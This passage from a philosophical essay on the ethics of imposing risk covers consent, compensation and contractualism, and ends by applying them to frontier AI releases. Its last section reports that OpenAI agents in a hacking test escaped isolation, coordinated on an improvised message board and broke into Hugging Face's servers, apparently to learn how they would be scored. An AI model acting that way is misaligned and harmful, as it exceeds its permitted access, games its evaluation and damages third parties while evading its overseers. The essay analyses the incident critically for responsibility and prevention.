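In the second row, the villagers may have good reasons for their price, since the danger is to their bodies and homes. Under the liability rule, they receive the same compensation as people who hardly minded the danger would. A court could try to establish what each villager would have accepted, but after an accident everyone has a reason to name a high figure.

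Nozick saw another unfairness, which would remain even if the court set the right price. Suppose the villagers would accept $45,000 and the court awards exactly that. They are no worse off than with the wall, so they are fully compensated by Nozick's definition. But the company keeps the entire $15,000 gain, which the two sides would have bargained over in a voluntary sale. Nozick had no theory of the fair price, but he saw no reason why every exchange should take place at the price that is best for the buyer.

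Calabresi and Melamed's main reason for liability rules was that bargaining is often too costly, as it is between drivers and everyone they might hit. Nozick agreed that prior consent is sometimes impossible or extremely expensive to get, but he thought that efficiency alone could not justify crossing someone's boundary for a marginal benefit. The claim that bargaining is too costly is also much stronger for a driver than for a factory that knows who its neighbours are.

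### Why payment does not remove fear

Nozick also asked why a society shouldn't allow any injury, provided the victim gets full payment. Someone who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke an arm and won $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger threatened to break that person's arm sometime in the next month and promised $2,000 if it happened, the person would jump at every noise rather than look forward to the money. Not every threat causes this kind of fear. If the stranger might instead take the person's car and would pay for it in full, the person could sleep well enough.

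If a system permits people to break others' arms as long as they compensate the victims, everyone else lives in fear without compensation. The system causes that fear, so no particular attacker is responsible for compensating them. Nozick took this as a reason to prohibit acts that people would fear even if they were guaranteed compensation.

The glue factory may be an act of this kind for some of its neighbours. After one household falls seriously ill, the other ninety-nine may lie awake worrying when the wind changes, and damages paid to the sick household don't compensate them. McCarthy suggests that the injurer could promise more than full compensation, to make up for the worry too. That would help people who worry about money, but Nozick had already imagined paying an extra $500 for the broken arm and thought people would still be afraid.

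Fear is a limited basis for a right not to be put at risk. Steigleder notes that many people never learn of the risks they bear, and that someone has to decide whether a fear is reasonable. If the right depended on fear, a company might do better to keep its fumes secret or, as Nozick wondered in a footnote, to hand out tranquillisers. Nozick also conceded that people who grew up among frequent random dangers might stop minding them, in which case fear would not explain very deeply why it is wrong to impose them.

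### What different kinds of consent can do

If the neighbours' permission matters, much depends on what counts as giving it. Four different things are called consent, and some justify far more than others.

| Kind of consent | In the glue case | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| **Express** | All hundred households sign an agreement | The risks that the company described to them |
| **Tacit** | A family moves in, knowing about the fumes | Risks the family could have avoided at a bearable cost |
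| **Hypothetical** | The company reasons that any sensible household would agree | Acts in an emergency, when asking is impossible |
| **Collective** | Sixty households vote for the factory and forty against | A public decision, but not the claim that the forty agreed |

Express consent is the clearest kind of consent. Nozick writes that "Voluntary consent opens the border for crossings", and a company that exposes people to a risk doesn't wrong those who knew the odds and freely signed an agreement to bear it. The agreement doesn't cover a baby born next year or a risk that the company left out of it.

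Tacit consent is easier to get than express consent, but it is weaker evidence that someone has agreed to a risk. David Hume made the classic objection in 1748, when he compared a poor man who stays in his country to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. Staying on board doesn't show that the man accepts the captain's authority, since he would have to jump into the sea to leave. Likewise, living beside a factory doesn't show that a family accepts its risks if they can't afford to live elsewhere, though the objection doesn't apply to a family that could live anywhere.

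Hypothetical consent is most convincing when a doctor operates on an unconscious patient whose life is in danger, because the doctor can't ask and nearly everyone would say yes. The glue company could ask its neighbours. Hansson adds that reasonable people differ in their attitudes to risk, so there may be nothing they would all accept. Suppose the company offers each neighbour $1,500 a year to bear a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. A neighbour who goes by expected value and puts her life at $10 million would accept, because the risk costs her $1,000. One who compares only the worst outcomes would refuse. Hansson argues that if everyone in the hypothetical agreement follows the same rule for risk, that rule justifies the result and the agreement adds nothing.

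Collective consent fits decisions that a whole town has to make together, such as where to put a waste plant. A fair vote gives the losers a reason to accept the outcome, but they still haven't consented to the risk. Who gets to vote also matters, because a town of ten thousand that wants the jobs could easily outvote the hundred households downwind.

People have often proposed bringing informed consent from medicine into engineering and planning. A patient who has heard the risks of an operation can refuse it, and the doctor then doesn't operate. But if each neighbour of a proposed factory can refuse, one refusal stops it for everyone. If each neighbour is 99% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all agree is about 37% for a hundred neighbours and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. Anyone who sees that the company needs their signature can also hold out for most of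 its profit. If nobody has a veto, the company may consult its neighbours and even persuade most of them, but it doesn't have the informed consent of those who refuse. A company planning a large project therefore has to either stop at the first refusal or give up the claim that everyone consented.

Requiring consent also raises practical problems. Fumes don't stop at a particular house, so it is unclear whom to ask, and companies usually ask only after they have settled their plans. Neighbours might gain more from a say in where the factory goes and how it works than from a chance to accept or reject the finished design. Such a say is valuable, but it doesn't give them a right to refuse.

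### Bystanders to medical research

In a controlled human infection study, researchers deliberately infect volunteers with a disease to test a vaccine or learn how the disease works. The volunteers are told about the danger and may refuse. But a volunteer might infect somebody else, and according to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, American rules set no specific limit on the risks to people outside the study and don't require their consent. The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch finds this hard to reconcile with the equal moral standing of participants and bystanders, and one would expect more protection for people who never volunteered.

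Some ethicists think researchers should seek consent from bystanders they can identify, or from the local community. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes an alternative in which researchers reduce the risk to third parties to "near zero" through strict laboratory safety and by isolating volunteers while they are infectious. Researchers would then not need consent from outsiders, but the volunteers would bear a considerable burden. The risk is easier to reduce in some places. *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* reports that researchers have run malaria studies in cities without the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which leaves little risk to others unless an infected volunteer gives blood.

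The Zika virus, which became a major emergency in Brazil and neighbouring countries in 2015, is a harder case. *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?* explains that most infected adults have no symptoms, but a woman who catches the virus in pregnancy can pass it to the fetus, which may suffer severe brain and eye damage. Volunteers in a challenge trial would therefore face a fairly mild risk, but the virus could spread from them through mosquitoes or sex, and the gravest danger would be to people who could not consent. In 2017 an ethics panel set up by American research agencies judged such a trial premature, partly because of the risk to bystanders. By the *Fourth Controlled Human Infection Model (CHIM) meeting* in 2023, researchers were discussing a protocol that enrolled only women, and they recommended starting in countries where the virus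 does not circulate.

Nobody has said how close to zero a "near zero" risk must be, and a small chance of infecting one partner could lead to many further infections. The standard can also forbid too much. Suppose a Zika trial without isolation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an outbreak that damaged five babies, but would bring forward a vaccine that spared fifty babies in the same region. The expected harm is 0.005 babies against fifty spared, and the women of that region might well want the trial to go ahead. The standard seems right when isolation is possible, because it shifts the burden to volunteers who can refuse it. But when isolation is impossible, applying the standard strictly protects bystanders from a tiny risk by leaving them exposed to a much larger one.

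Ordinary industry is held to a looser standard than either rule. The glue company exposes each household to a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of serious illness to make cheaper glue, and nobody expects it to reduce that risk to near zero. Perhaps researchers are too cautious, or people have grown used to factories.

### A fair system of risks

Hansson starts from the right not to be put at risk and asks when others may override it. He works towards an answer through five rules, each correcting a fault in the one before.

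| Nobody should be exposed to a risk unless... | What is wrong with the rule |
|---|---|
| **1. a greater benefit outweighs it** | The benefit may go to somebody else |
| **2. a greater benefit to that person outweighs it** | It would stop all car traffic, since strangers' driving does her no good |
| **3. rule 2 is met, or everyone shares the same risk and she gains overall** | It allows people to trade only risks of the same kind |
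| **4. it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage** | One class could take nearly all the gains |
| **5. it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage** | Hansson's own proposal, which he calls preliminary |

The move from the third rule to the fourth matters most to outsiders. A factory near your house makes a product you never use, and a distant factory makes one you do use. Someone who lives near the distant factory uses the product made near you but not the one made near them. Each of you bears a risk so that the other can have a product, although neither of you benefits from the factory nearby. Fletcher would see two nonreciprocal risks, while Hansson sees an exchange.

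Charles Fried had earlier proposed something similar, a pool of "normal" risks that people would agree to impose on each other for the sake of their own freedom. Nozick objected that a child who dies in an accident has borne the risks without getting the chance to impose them. The same objection applies to Hansson's rule, since a system that benefits nearly everyone can still be a disaster for a child who dies at six.

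The glue factory illustrates the last two rules. Suppose each household near it gains 3 units a year from goods that other factories make, and loses 0.1 in expected harm from the fumes. The system benefits these households, so it passes the fourth rule. If families across town gain the same 3 units but bear a tenth of the risk, the fifth rule may forbid the arrangement or require something extra for the households near the factory. Hansson doesn't say how equal the shares must be, or what alternative the system should be compared with. In his own example of a society with a protected upper class, the workers do slightly better than they would outside society, which is a very low standard.

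His rule covers whether the company may expose its neighbours, but not who pays when one of them falls ill. As with the road that the company might pay for, the sick household gains little compared with what it loses. A system that regularly left a few people in that position when the others could easily share the loss would be hard to call equitable. A duty to pay may therefore be part of what makes the exposure permissible.

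Hansson's rule avoids the stalemate by giving no one a veto, but the neighbour keeps a claim to fair treatment. The company has to give sufficient reasons for exposing this particular neighbour, whereas the ordinary cost-benefit approach requires it to show that the risk as a whole is worth taking.

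## Whether a risk can be justified to each person exposed to it

Hansson asks the company to give each neighbour sufficient reasons for exposing him, but he does not say what makes a reason sufficient. T. M. Scanlon, the philosopher who invented the television technician case that Keating adapted, offers a test. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposed that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it.

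Philosophers call this theory contractualism, but it doesn't rest on any agreement, real or hypothetical. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets the name, because he is concerned with the reasons each person has for accepting or rejecting a principle. He also thinks his original formulation has serious problems, but he still finds it fruitful to ask whether we can justify our conduct to other people.

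Scanlon tests general principles rather than single acts, partly because small effects add up for the person who suffers them. A polluter who shortens a neighbour's life by less than a minute does her almost no harm, but a principle that lets everyone pollute in this way might shorten her life by years. She can object to everything the principle would permit, including many small hazards that a threshold would ignore if it were applied to each one separately. People also have reason to want both to avoid harm and to be assured that others will not harm them.

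### Complaints that do not add up

Two rules limit what counts as reasonable rejection. Under the individualist restriction, a person may object to a principle only because of what it does to her, and she can't add other people's complaints to her own. Under the greater-burden principle, she can't reasonably reject a principle because it burdens her if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Burdens can include more than losses of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives the example of a rule that allocates burdens by race. Someone may reject it even if a lottery would leave her just as badly off, because the rule fails to respect her as a person.

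These rules, unlike the cost-benefit test, do not allow the disappointment of the billion television viewers to be added together, and the technician's complaint is stronger than any one viewer's.

The individualist restriction is harder to accept in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Unless doctors act, a person called Blue and a million other people will all die at 30. One treatment would let Blue live to 70, and another would let everyone live to 35. Blue would lose 35 years if the doctors chose the second treatment, while each of the others would lose only 5 if the doctors chose the first. The restriction therefore favours Blue, even though the others would together lose five million years of life. Parfit thought this conclusion clearly false. Contractualists can accept it or let people combine their complaints in some cases, but if they allow this freely, they return to adding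 up gains and losses.

### Prospects and outcomes

Contractualists disagree about how to treat harm that is only possible. Johann Frick, Rahul Kumar and Aaron James defend ex ante contractualism, which compares people's prospects before anyone knows who will suffer. They discount each person's complaint by the chance that the harm will happen to her. Sophia Reibetanz defends ex post contractualism, arguing that if we know a principle will harm someone, that person has a complaint based on the full harm, even if we can't yet say who it will be. Ex post contractualists still decide before the event, based on the outcomes they expect. According to Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019), Scanlon first took the ex post side and later moved to the ex ante one.

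In Reibetanz's main example, a hundred labourers are about to work in a field that contains one unexploded mine. You have the only device that can remove it, but going out in bad weather will give you pneumonia. If you stay in bed, the mine will certainly injure one of the labourers, ten times as badly as pneumonia would harm you. Frick's example concerns a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of death. Only one of the vaccines can be made.

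| | Cost-benefit test | Ex ante contractualism | Ex post contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mine** | Total harm of 10 against 1: remove the mine | Complaints of 0.1 against 1: stay in bed | Complaints of 10 against 1: remove the mine |
| **Vaccines** | About 1,000 deaths against a million paralysed legs: risky vaccine | A 1 in 1,000 risk of death against certain paralysis: risky vaccine | A death against a paralysed leg: paralysing vaccine |

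Most people would remove the mine and choose the risky vaccine, so each version of contractualism gets one case wrong, while the cost-benefit test gets both right. Reibetanz's point about the mine seems correct, since not knowing which labourer will be hurt is a poor reason to take his injury less seriously. The ex ante view also gives a company a reason not to find out who is in danger. If a test could show which neighbours had a trait that made a fume deadly to them, running it would, on that view, make their complaints much stronger.

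Frick defends the ex ante view with the case of Clara, a single child choosing between the same two vaccines. It would make sense for her to take the risky one, and she would have no complaint if she were unlucky. Frick finds it odd that an unlucky child should gain a complaint merely because many others faced the same gamble. The argument is persuasive for vaccines, where each child gets the benefit in return for the risk, but much less so for outsiders such as the glue company's neighbours, who bear the danger while other people enjoy the savings.

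Ex ante contractualism also seems to permit a rule that lets doctors perform painful experiments on a few people chosen at random. The rule might improve everyone's prospects, because medicine would advance and any one person would probably not be chosen. Frick answers that each stage of such a scheme must be justifiable to each person at the time, and nobody could justify the experiment to an unwilling person once selected. This requirement does not protect the glue company's neighbours, because the company never does anything to a person it knows it will harm.

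The ex ante view can nevertheless be stricter than the cost-benefit test. In the version of the tank case with ten neighbours, the wall costs $60,000 and cuts each neighbour's yearly risk of death by an amount worth $4,000. The total benefit is $40,000, so the cost-benefit test does not require the wall. But if the company passes the cost on to 100,000 customers, each pays 60 cents. A contractualist compares 60 cents with $4,000 and requires the wall. If a single owner had to pay the whole $60,000, a contractualist would compare that sum with $4,000 and would not require it.

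If a cost matters less when many people share it, as seems reasonable, then the $250,000 vault would also be required, because it would cost each customer $2.50 and remove a risk worth $990 to each neighbour. The vault would cost about $250 million for each death it prevented.

Frick also describes a case that is difficult for his own position. A miner, Gareth, is trapped underground, and the money needed to rescue him could instead cut the other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%. With a hundred other miners, the safety work would save about two lives, and Frick would rescue Gareth. With a million, it would save about 20,000, yet each miner's risk would still fall by only 2 percentage points, while Gareth would lose his life. Frick concludes that we may owe it to Gareth to rescue him and still be right, all things considered, to spend the money on safety. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism,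 and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly concludes that ex ante contractualism identifies important considerations but may not supply a whole ethics of risk.

### Air travel

Ashford (2003) makes the best-known objection to the ex post view in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*. Parts sometimes fall off planes, and sooner or later one will badly injure somebody on the ground. That person's complaint is stronger than any one passenger's complaint about having to stay at home, so ex post contractualists would have to forbid air travel. Ashford points out that many ordinary activities carry a remote risk of this kind. Barbara Fried goes further in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, arguing that many contractualist principles amount to adding up complaints under another name, and that the rest would forbid all action if applied to everyday risks. A strict right against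 risk threatens to cause the same paralysis.

In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) thinks this overstates the problem. He would give a complaint its full weight only if the harm is foreseeable, meaning almost certain to happen to someone. As a rough guide, he counts a harm as foreseeable if each of *n* people faces a risk of about 1 in *n*. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person is harmed at those odds is only about 63%, which is far from almost certain.

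Whether harm is foreseeable also depends on how much activity we consider at once. Any one chemical tank will probably not leak this year, but in an industry of a thousand tanks a few will. An ex post contractualist could therefore permit a tank when considering it alone for one year, but not when considering the whole industry. Since Scanlon's test applies to general principles, it seems more natural to consider the industry, and doing so makes the ex post view about as strict as Ashford feared.

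### An Amish farmer under a flight path

Endörfer compares the two views using a case from Kumar. Jeb is an Amish farmer who lives under a busy flight path. Debris from a plane hits him while he is working in his field, and he loses his left arm. He could not have foreseen it, and he has never gained anything from air travel. Ten million people are in his position, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit over a lifetime, so we should expect about ten injuries.

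Kumar holds that a principle permitting air travel is plausibly justifiable to people like Jeb if it requires due care and gives anyone who is hurt a claim to compensation. Cai (2022), in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, defends a more general compensation principle, under which people may impose a risk only if its victims are guaranteed enough compensation to reduce their harm to a reasonable extent. Cai thinks everyone who benefits from the risk should share the cost, and sees this as a case for social insurance. If a hundred million people fly, paying $500,000 to each of ten victims costs each traveller 5 cents. Jeb, who doesn't fly, would pay nothing. Keating similarly holds that those who gain from an activity should pay for its accidents, but Cai's proposal does not depend on lawsuits.

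Endörfer accepts a principle of this kind, but he denies that ex ante contractualists, who include Cai and Kumar, can justify it. He compares two ways of spending the same money, assuming that $500,000 would fully compensate for an injury like Jeb's.

| | Pay only people who are injured | Pay everyone exposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Each injured person receives** | $500,000 | $0.50 |
| **Each uninjured person receives** | Nothing | $0.50 |
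| **Expected value to each person beforehand** | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| **Expected total cost** | $5 million | $5 million |

These schemes are McCarthy's Natural Lottery Rule and Direct Payment Rule with figures added. Before any accident, someone who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer one scheme to the other. If the airlines offered everyone $1 and nothing more, she would take the dollar. On the ex ante view, we judge principles only from the position people are in before any accident, so Jeb has no grounds for rejecting the scheme that leaves him with 50 cents and one arm. Endörfer thinks it is callous to tell Jeb that he has already received what he was owed.

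One reply is that we would still have to help Jeb because he needs help. Scanlon accepts a duty to prevent something very bad from happening to someone when that takes only a slight or moderate sacrifice. Endörfer answers that if this duty covers only bandages and a lift to hospital, it leaves Jeb far worse off than he needs to be, which is still callous. But if it is worth as much to Jeb as the $500,000, then ex post contractualists could permit air travel too, and ex ante contractualists would lose their main argument against the ex post view.

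An ex ante contractualist could accept the second option and welcome the agreement. But a duty to help anyone in need doesn't explain why the people who fly owe Jeb something that other strangers don't.

Cai argues that guaranteed compensation would reduce the fear of everyone who lives with the risk. Endörfer doubts that a one-in-a-million risk frightens people much, and a slightly larger payment to each person could make up for any fear it does cause.

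He treats risk aversion the same way. Most people would rather have secure cover against a large loss than its expected value in cash, but they would accept a large enough cash payment instead. He mentions $10,000 each, which would total $100 billion for ten million people. Endörfer replies that contractualists can't object to the total, because they can consider only each contributor's share, which may be small if enough people contribute. Offering both payments, 50 cents to everyone and $500,000 to the injured, doesn't help either, because someone who cares only about expected value would be just as happy with $1 and no cover.

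His argument about risk aversion has a gap, because he compares a larger cash payment with cover that costs less. Suppose people under flight paths value the cover at $2 each, although it costs only 50 cents a head. They would prefer $3 in cash to the cover alone. But $3 a head would also pay for the cover and leave each person $2.50 in cash, a combination worth $4.50 to them. They could reasonably reject the $3 in favour of that combination, and the same is true of any larger sum. Scanlon's test relies on reasons that people in a given position normally have, so it doesn't matter if Jeb himself happens to enjoy gambling.

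So ex ante contractualists can probably justify paying people after an injury, as long as they assume ordinary caution about large losses. They may not be able to justify the full $500,000, because people want insurance mainly for losses that leave them needing more money, such as medical bills and lost earnings, and may not want to pay for insurance against pain. The ex ante explanation is also odd, because it justifies paying Jeb on the grounds that insurance was worth having before the accident, when the obvious reason to pay him is that he has lost an arm.

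### When the victims are sure to be paid

On the ex post view, Jeb is paid for the harm to his arm. If he receives $500,000, he is by assumption no worse off than if the debris had missed him, so he no longer has a strong complaint. The greatest burden would then fall on people who had to give up flying if it were banned, so nobody could reasonably reject air travel with compensation. Guaranteed payment therefore removes much of Ashford's objection. Ex post contractualists can permit even quite dangerous activities if money can fully compensate for the injuries and payment is guaranteed.

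That second condition rules out companies too small to pay for the harm they might do, since the people they endanger could reject a principle that relied on a promise the company couldn't keep. If compensation would be ruinously expensive, those who have to pay it can also object, and Endörfer thinks ex post contractualists should then tend to forbid the activity.

Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people load five rounds into a six-chambered gun, point it at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, provided they pay for any injury. Contractualists on both sides can reject this rule because it fails to respect the stranger, whatever the compensation. Nozick also thought some acts should be forbidden even if the victim would be paid in full, but his reason was the fear they cause.

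### Harm that money cannot make good

If the debris kills Jeb, no payment can remove his complaint. Endörfer still sees two ways to permit some deadly activities. First, ex post contractualists can discount the harm when the chance of anyone dying is low enough. Second, an activity may be permissible when banning it would also lead to deaths. If letting ambulances speed will kill one person and making them obey the traffic rules will kill two, the strongest complaint on each side is a death. Scanlon's argument for breaking such ties would let the ambulances speed, because otherwise the second of the two could object that her life had made no difference to the decision.

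This covers ambulances, lorries carrying food and medicine, and planes carrying organs for transplant, but not a flight to a beach. If people on the ground are certain to die and nobody would suffer a comparable loss from a ban, Endörfer concludes that ex post contractualists must forbid the flight. He accepts this and suggests that perhaps planes should not fly over houses, and builders should not start work until we can expect nobody to die on the site.

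Endörfer's conclusion is much stricter than Keating's standards for irreparable injury, which also give grave harm priority over convenience but ignore insignificant risks. A one-in-a-million chance over a seventy-year life is about 1 in 70 million a year, far below the one in a million a year that counted as significant in the tank example. A single household would sensibly ignore such a risk, but Endörfer's view forbids it once enough households are exposed. The size of the exposed population therefore matters a great deal, even though the theory was meant to consider people one by one.

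Endörfer answers that the alternative also has a drawback, because it allows people to cause deaths they can foresee for the sake of minor gains. That fairly describes holiday flights and most driving. It may be a reason to take more precautions, but few people would conclude that the flights must stop.

Suikkanen looks for a middle way by counting each harm in full, as ex post contractualists do, while also letting people complain about the risk they had to live with. In the vaccine case, a child with a paralysed leg can complain about the leg and about having faced certain paralysis. Suikkanen argues that these complaints together can outweigh those of a child who died after facing only a 1 in 1,000 risk.

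This seems to count the paralysis twice. Suikkanen also says that we can adjust the weight of risk to reach whatever verdicts we find plausible, so we can't use the theory to determine which verdicts are right. The theory also makes little progress for outsiders. Jeb gains a second complaint, about the danger he lived under, and the passengers gain one only if a ban on flying would put them in danger too.

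Keating's more practical response is to regulate irreparable harms before anyone is hurt. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* defends this as a collective responsibility, but regulators would still have to decide how much danger is fair.

### Whose chance of harm

Ex ante contractualists also need to know how likely each person is to suffer harm. In *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, the philosopher Susanne Burri (2022) doubts that anyone can usually know this. In her example, a Pit Bull's owner uses national statistics to work out that an hour's dog-walking has about a 1 in 730,000 chance of causing an accident. She multiplies this by ten because of the breed and by two because she lives in a crowded area. She then divides by five because she is experienced, by two because the dog is gentle and by two again because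 he is on a lead. Her guesses cancel out, leaving the estimate at 1 in 730,000. If the breed really raises the risk a thousandfold, the right figure is 1 in 7,300.

Better research would help, but it takes time and skill, and the necessary studies often don't exist. Burri argues that even an ideal statistician would often refuse to give a figure for one particular walker. If whether an act is permissible depended on that figure, there would often be no fact about whether someone may walk a dog, which is hard to believe.

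She thinks people should follow their society's rules of due care if the rules rest on data about the whole society and restrict freedom no more than necessary. Individuals could make exceptions that fit a rule's purpose. For example, a retired police dog handler might skip a compulsory beginners' course, and a novice shouldn't adopt an aggressive dog that could overpower him, even if he plans to obey the rules on leads.

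Burri's doubts count more heavily against paying everyone exposed than against paying the injured. Jeb's one-in-a-million risk is an average over ten million people. If his field lies where planes come in to land, his own risk may be ten times higher, and his payment should have been $5 instead of 50 cents. A promise to pay after an injury requires no estimate of individual risk, as McCarthy noted of his Natural Lottery Rule. Ex post contractualists still need to know whether to expect any injuries, but they can estimate that from the kind of society-wide data Burri accepts.

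Under Burri's proposal, a rule that keeps the total number of accidents low may still put most of the danger on a few people who gain nothing from it, and they could reasonably ask for the rule to be justified to them as well. Burri offers the proposal only for activities that society already regulates defensibly. A company that starts something new may have no such rule to follow and no accident records from which to write one.

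## Applying the accounts to the testing and release of frontier AI models

Frontier AI developers are in much the same position. Each new model can do things earlier ones could not, so accident records are short. The companies have also written many of the safety rules they follow.

### Who gains and who is exposed

When a developer releases a model, it earns revenue and its users get the model's help. Some people who never use it gain too, for example from medicines it helps to discover. The worst dangers also reach well beyond the users, since an engineered disease could infect people who have never used a chatbot. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company wrote to manage its own catastrophic risks, covers models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, models that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and models that speed up research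 enough to upset the balance of power between countries.

Subscribers would be exposed to the disease too. A restaurant customer who fears food poisoning can eat at home, but a subscriber who cancels is as exposed as before. Subscribers therefore have almost no reason to weigh this danger against the price, so the economist's reason for treating outsiders differently applies to them as well.

Developers test models before release, often with the usual safeguards off, to learn the full extent of what they can do. The results help developers choose safeguards, so outsiders benefit from the tests too. The people most exposed to the risks of testing are the owners of any computers that a model might reach by mistake.

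### What the companies weigh

Anthropic aims to ensure that, for the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". Every three to six months it publishes a report explaining whether it thinks the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". This test compares total benefits with total costs, though Anthropic quantifies neither. It addresses whether to go ahead and leaves open who should pay if something goes wrong.

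Companies can take competitors into account by considering marginal risk, the risk that their models add to what other companies' models would impose anyway. The first version of Anthropic's policy did not depend on what competitors did. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recalls, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", although it added that this situation had not yet arisen. When a marginal-risk argument plays a major part in a decision, the chief executive, the board and a separate oversight trust must all approve the decision.

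The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter about competitors. An internal safety group decides whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The factors it considers include "the baseline risk from other deployments" but not the model's benefits. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it rigorously confirms the release, adds no meaningful risk by making the change, announces the change, and remains more protective than the other developer. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

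### A release that passes the test

Suppose a developer has tested a new model and added every safeguard that the cost-benefit test requires. Releasing it would earn the developer $1 billion and give users $4 billion of benefit beyond what they pay. There is a 1% chance that the model would do $200 billion of harm to outsiders, an expected harm of $2 billion. The gains exceed the expected harm by $3 billion, so the release passes the test.

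| Rule | Developer's expected payoff | Decision | Expected harm left with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negligence** | +$1 billion | Releases | $2 billion |
| **Strict liability, developer can pay in full** | −$1 billion | Does not release | None |
| **Strict liability, developer has $50 billion** | +$0.5 billion | Releases | $1.5 billion |

In the last row, the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so a 1% chance of that loss has an expected cost of $0.5 billion. If the harm happens, outsiders recover a quarter of their losses. Any developer with less than $100 billion would release the model, and a richer one would not. Strict liability therefore deters the developers best able to pay, although the model is equally dangerous whoever releases it.

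Where strict liability does stop the release, it does so because the developer would pay for all the harm but keep only a fifth of the benefit. Society then loses a net gain of $3 billion. The developer would break even if it could collect another $1 billion from users without driving them away. Users would still be $3 billion better off, and the developer could compensate outsiders in full. A public subsidy of the same size would have a similar effect.

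The result also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. At 2.5%, the expected harm is $5 billion and the whole gain disappears. No developer has released enough comparable models to tell a 1% risk from a 2.5% one.

Posner would let the developer release the model and owe nothing. Fletcher would also allow the release but make the developer pay, because the outsiders impose no comparable danger on it. Keating would make it pay too, and would want the users to share the cost. With 500 million users, the expected harm comes to $4 each, half of what each gains. But he assumes that somebody will insure the loss, and $200 billion may be more than insurers would cover. Simons would find a developer with $50 billion at fault simply for releasing the model, because it can't assure outsiders that it would pay them. A strict right against risk would forbid the release until every outsider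 agreed.

Contractualists need to know how the harm would be spread. Suppose it would cost a million people $200,000 each, and any of the world's 8 billion people might be among them. With a 1% chance of the harm occurring, each person's expected loss is 25 cents, against the $8 that each user gains, so the ex ante view permits the release. On the ex post view, the answer depends on whether the harm is foreseeable, and Endörfer's two ways of deciding that give different answers. By his rough guide, a risk of 1 in 8 billion to each person would make the harm foreseeable, and the risk here is ten thousand times higher, at 1 in 800,000. But his definition requires near certainty that someone will be harmed, and there is a 99% chance that nobody will be. The guide works for falling aircraft parts because they hit people one at a time, but it fails here because a single event would hurt a million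 people together.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by giving thousands of agents, which are copies of a model working on their own, exercises in breaking into software. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages on an improvised board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the exercises.

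The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to a technical report by OpenAI. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that they were its own. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", as reported in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

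Any judgment of whether OpenAI was careful enough rests mostly on the company's own account, which the METR investigators did not check. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to a hacking exercise in which agents were using a shared system as a message board. They advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator control of that system. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company already had software for monitoring agents' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests.

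The testing was probably worth doing, so the cost-benefit test depends on whether the missing monitoring would have been worth its cost. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, put the computing bill for OpenAI's investigation at between $4 million and $15 million. Suppose that in early July there was a 10% chance of another escape, which monitoring would have prevented. Using the lower figure and ignoring harm to anyone else, the monitoring would have been worth $400,000. OpenAI had already built the software, so running it on these tests would probably have cost less.

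Hindsight may make the break-in look easier to prevent than it was. OpenAI says its monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day beforehand, but it tested a version that it had improved after learning what to look for. The agents also used previously unknown flaws. Still, the alert of 27 June came in time to act on, and OpenAI writes that the incident "should never have occurred". On this evidence OpenAI probably failed the test, so it would owe compensation under negligence as well as strict liability.

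If OpenAI had run every reasonable monitor and the agents had still escaped, the accounts would disagree about who should bear the losses. Under negligence, Hugging Face would bear its own. Fletcher would make OpenAI pay, because Hugging Face was not running similar tests that put OpenAI's computers at risk. Keating would too, because breaking into somebody's computers is at least as characteristic of a hacking test as damage by drunken sailors is of running a ship. Hugging Face might have found the flaws in its own servers first, but that would not necessarily excuse OpenAI, since Judge Friendly made the government pay even though the drydock's owner could have locked its valves.

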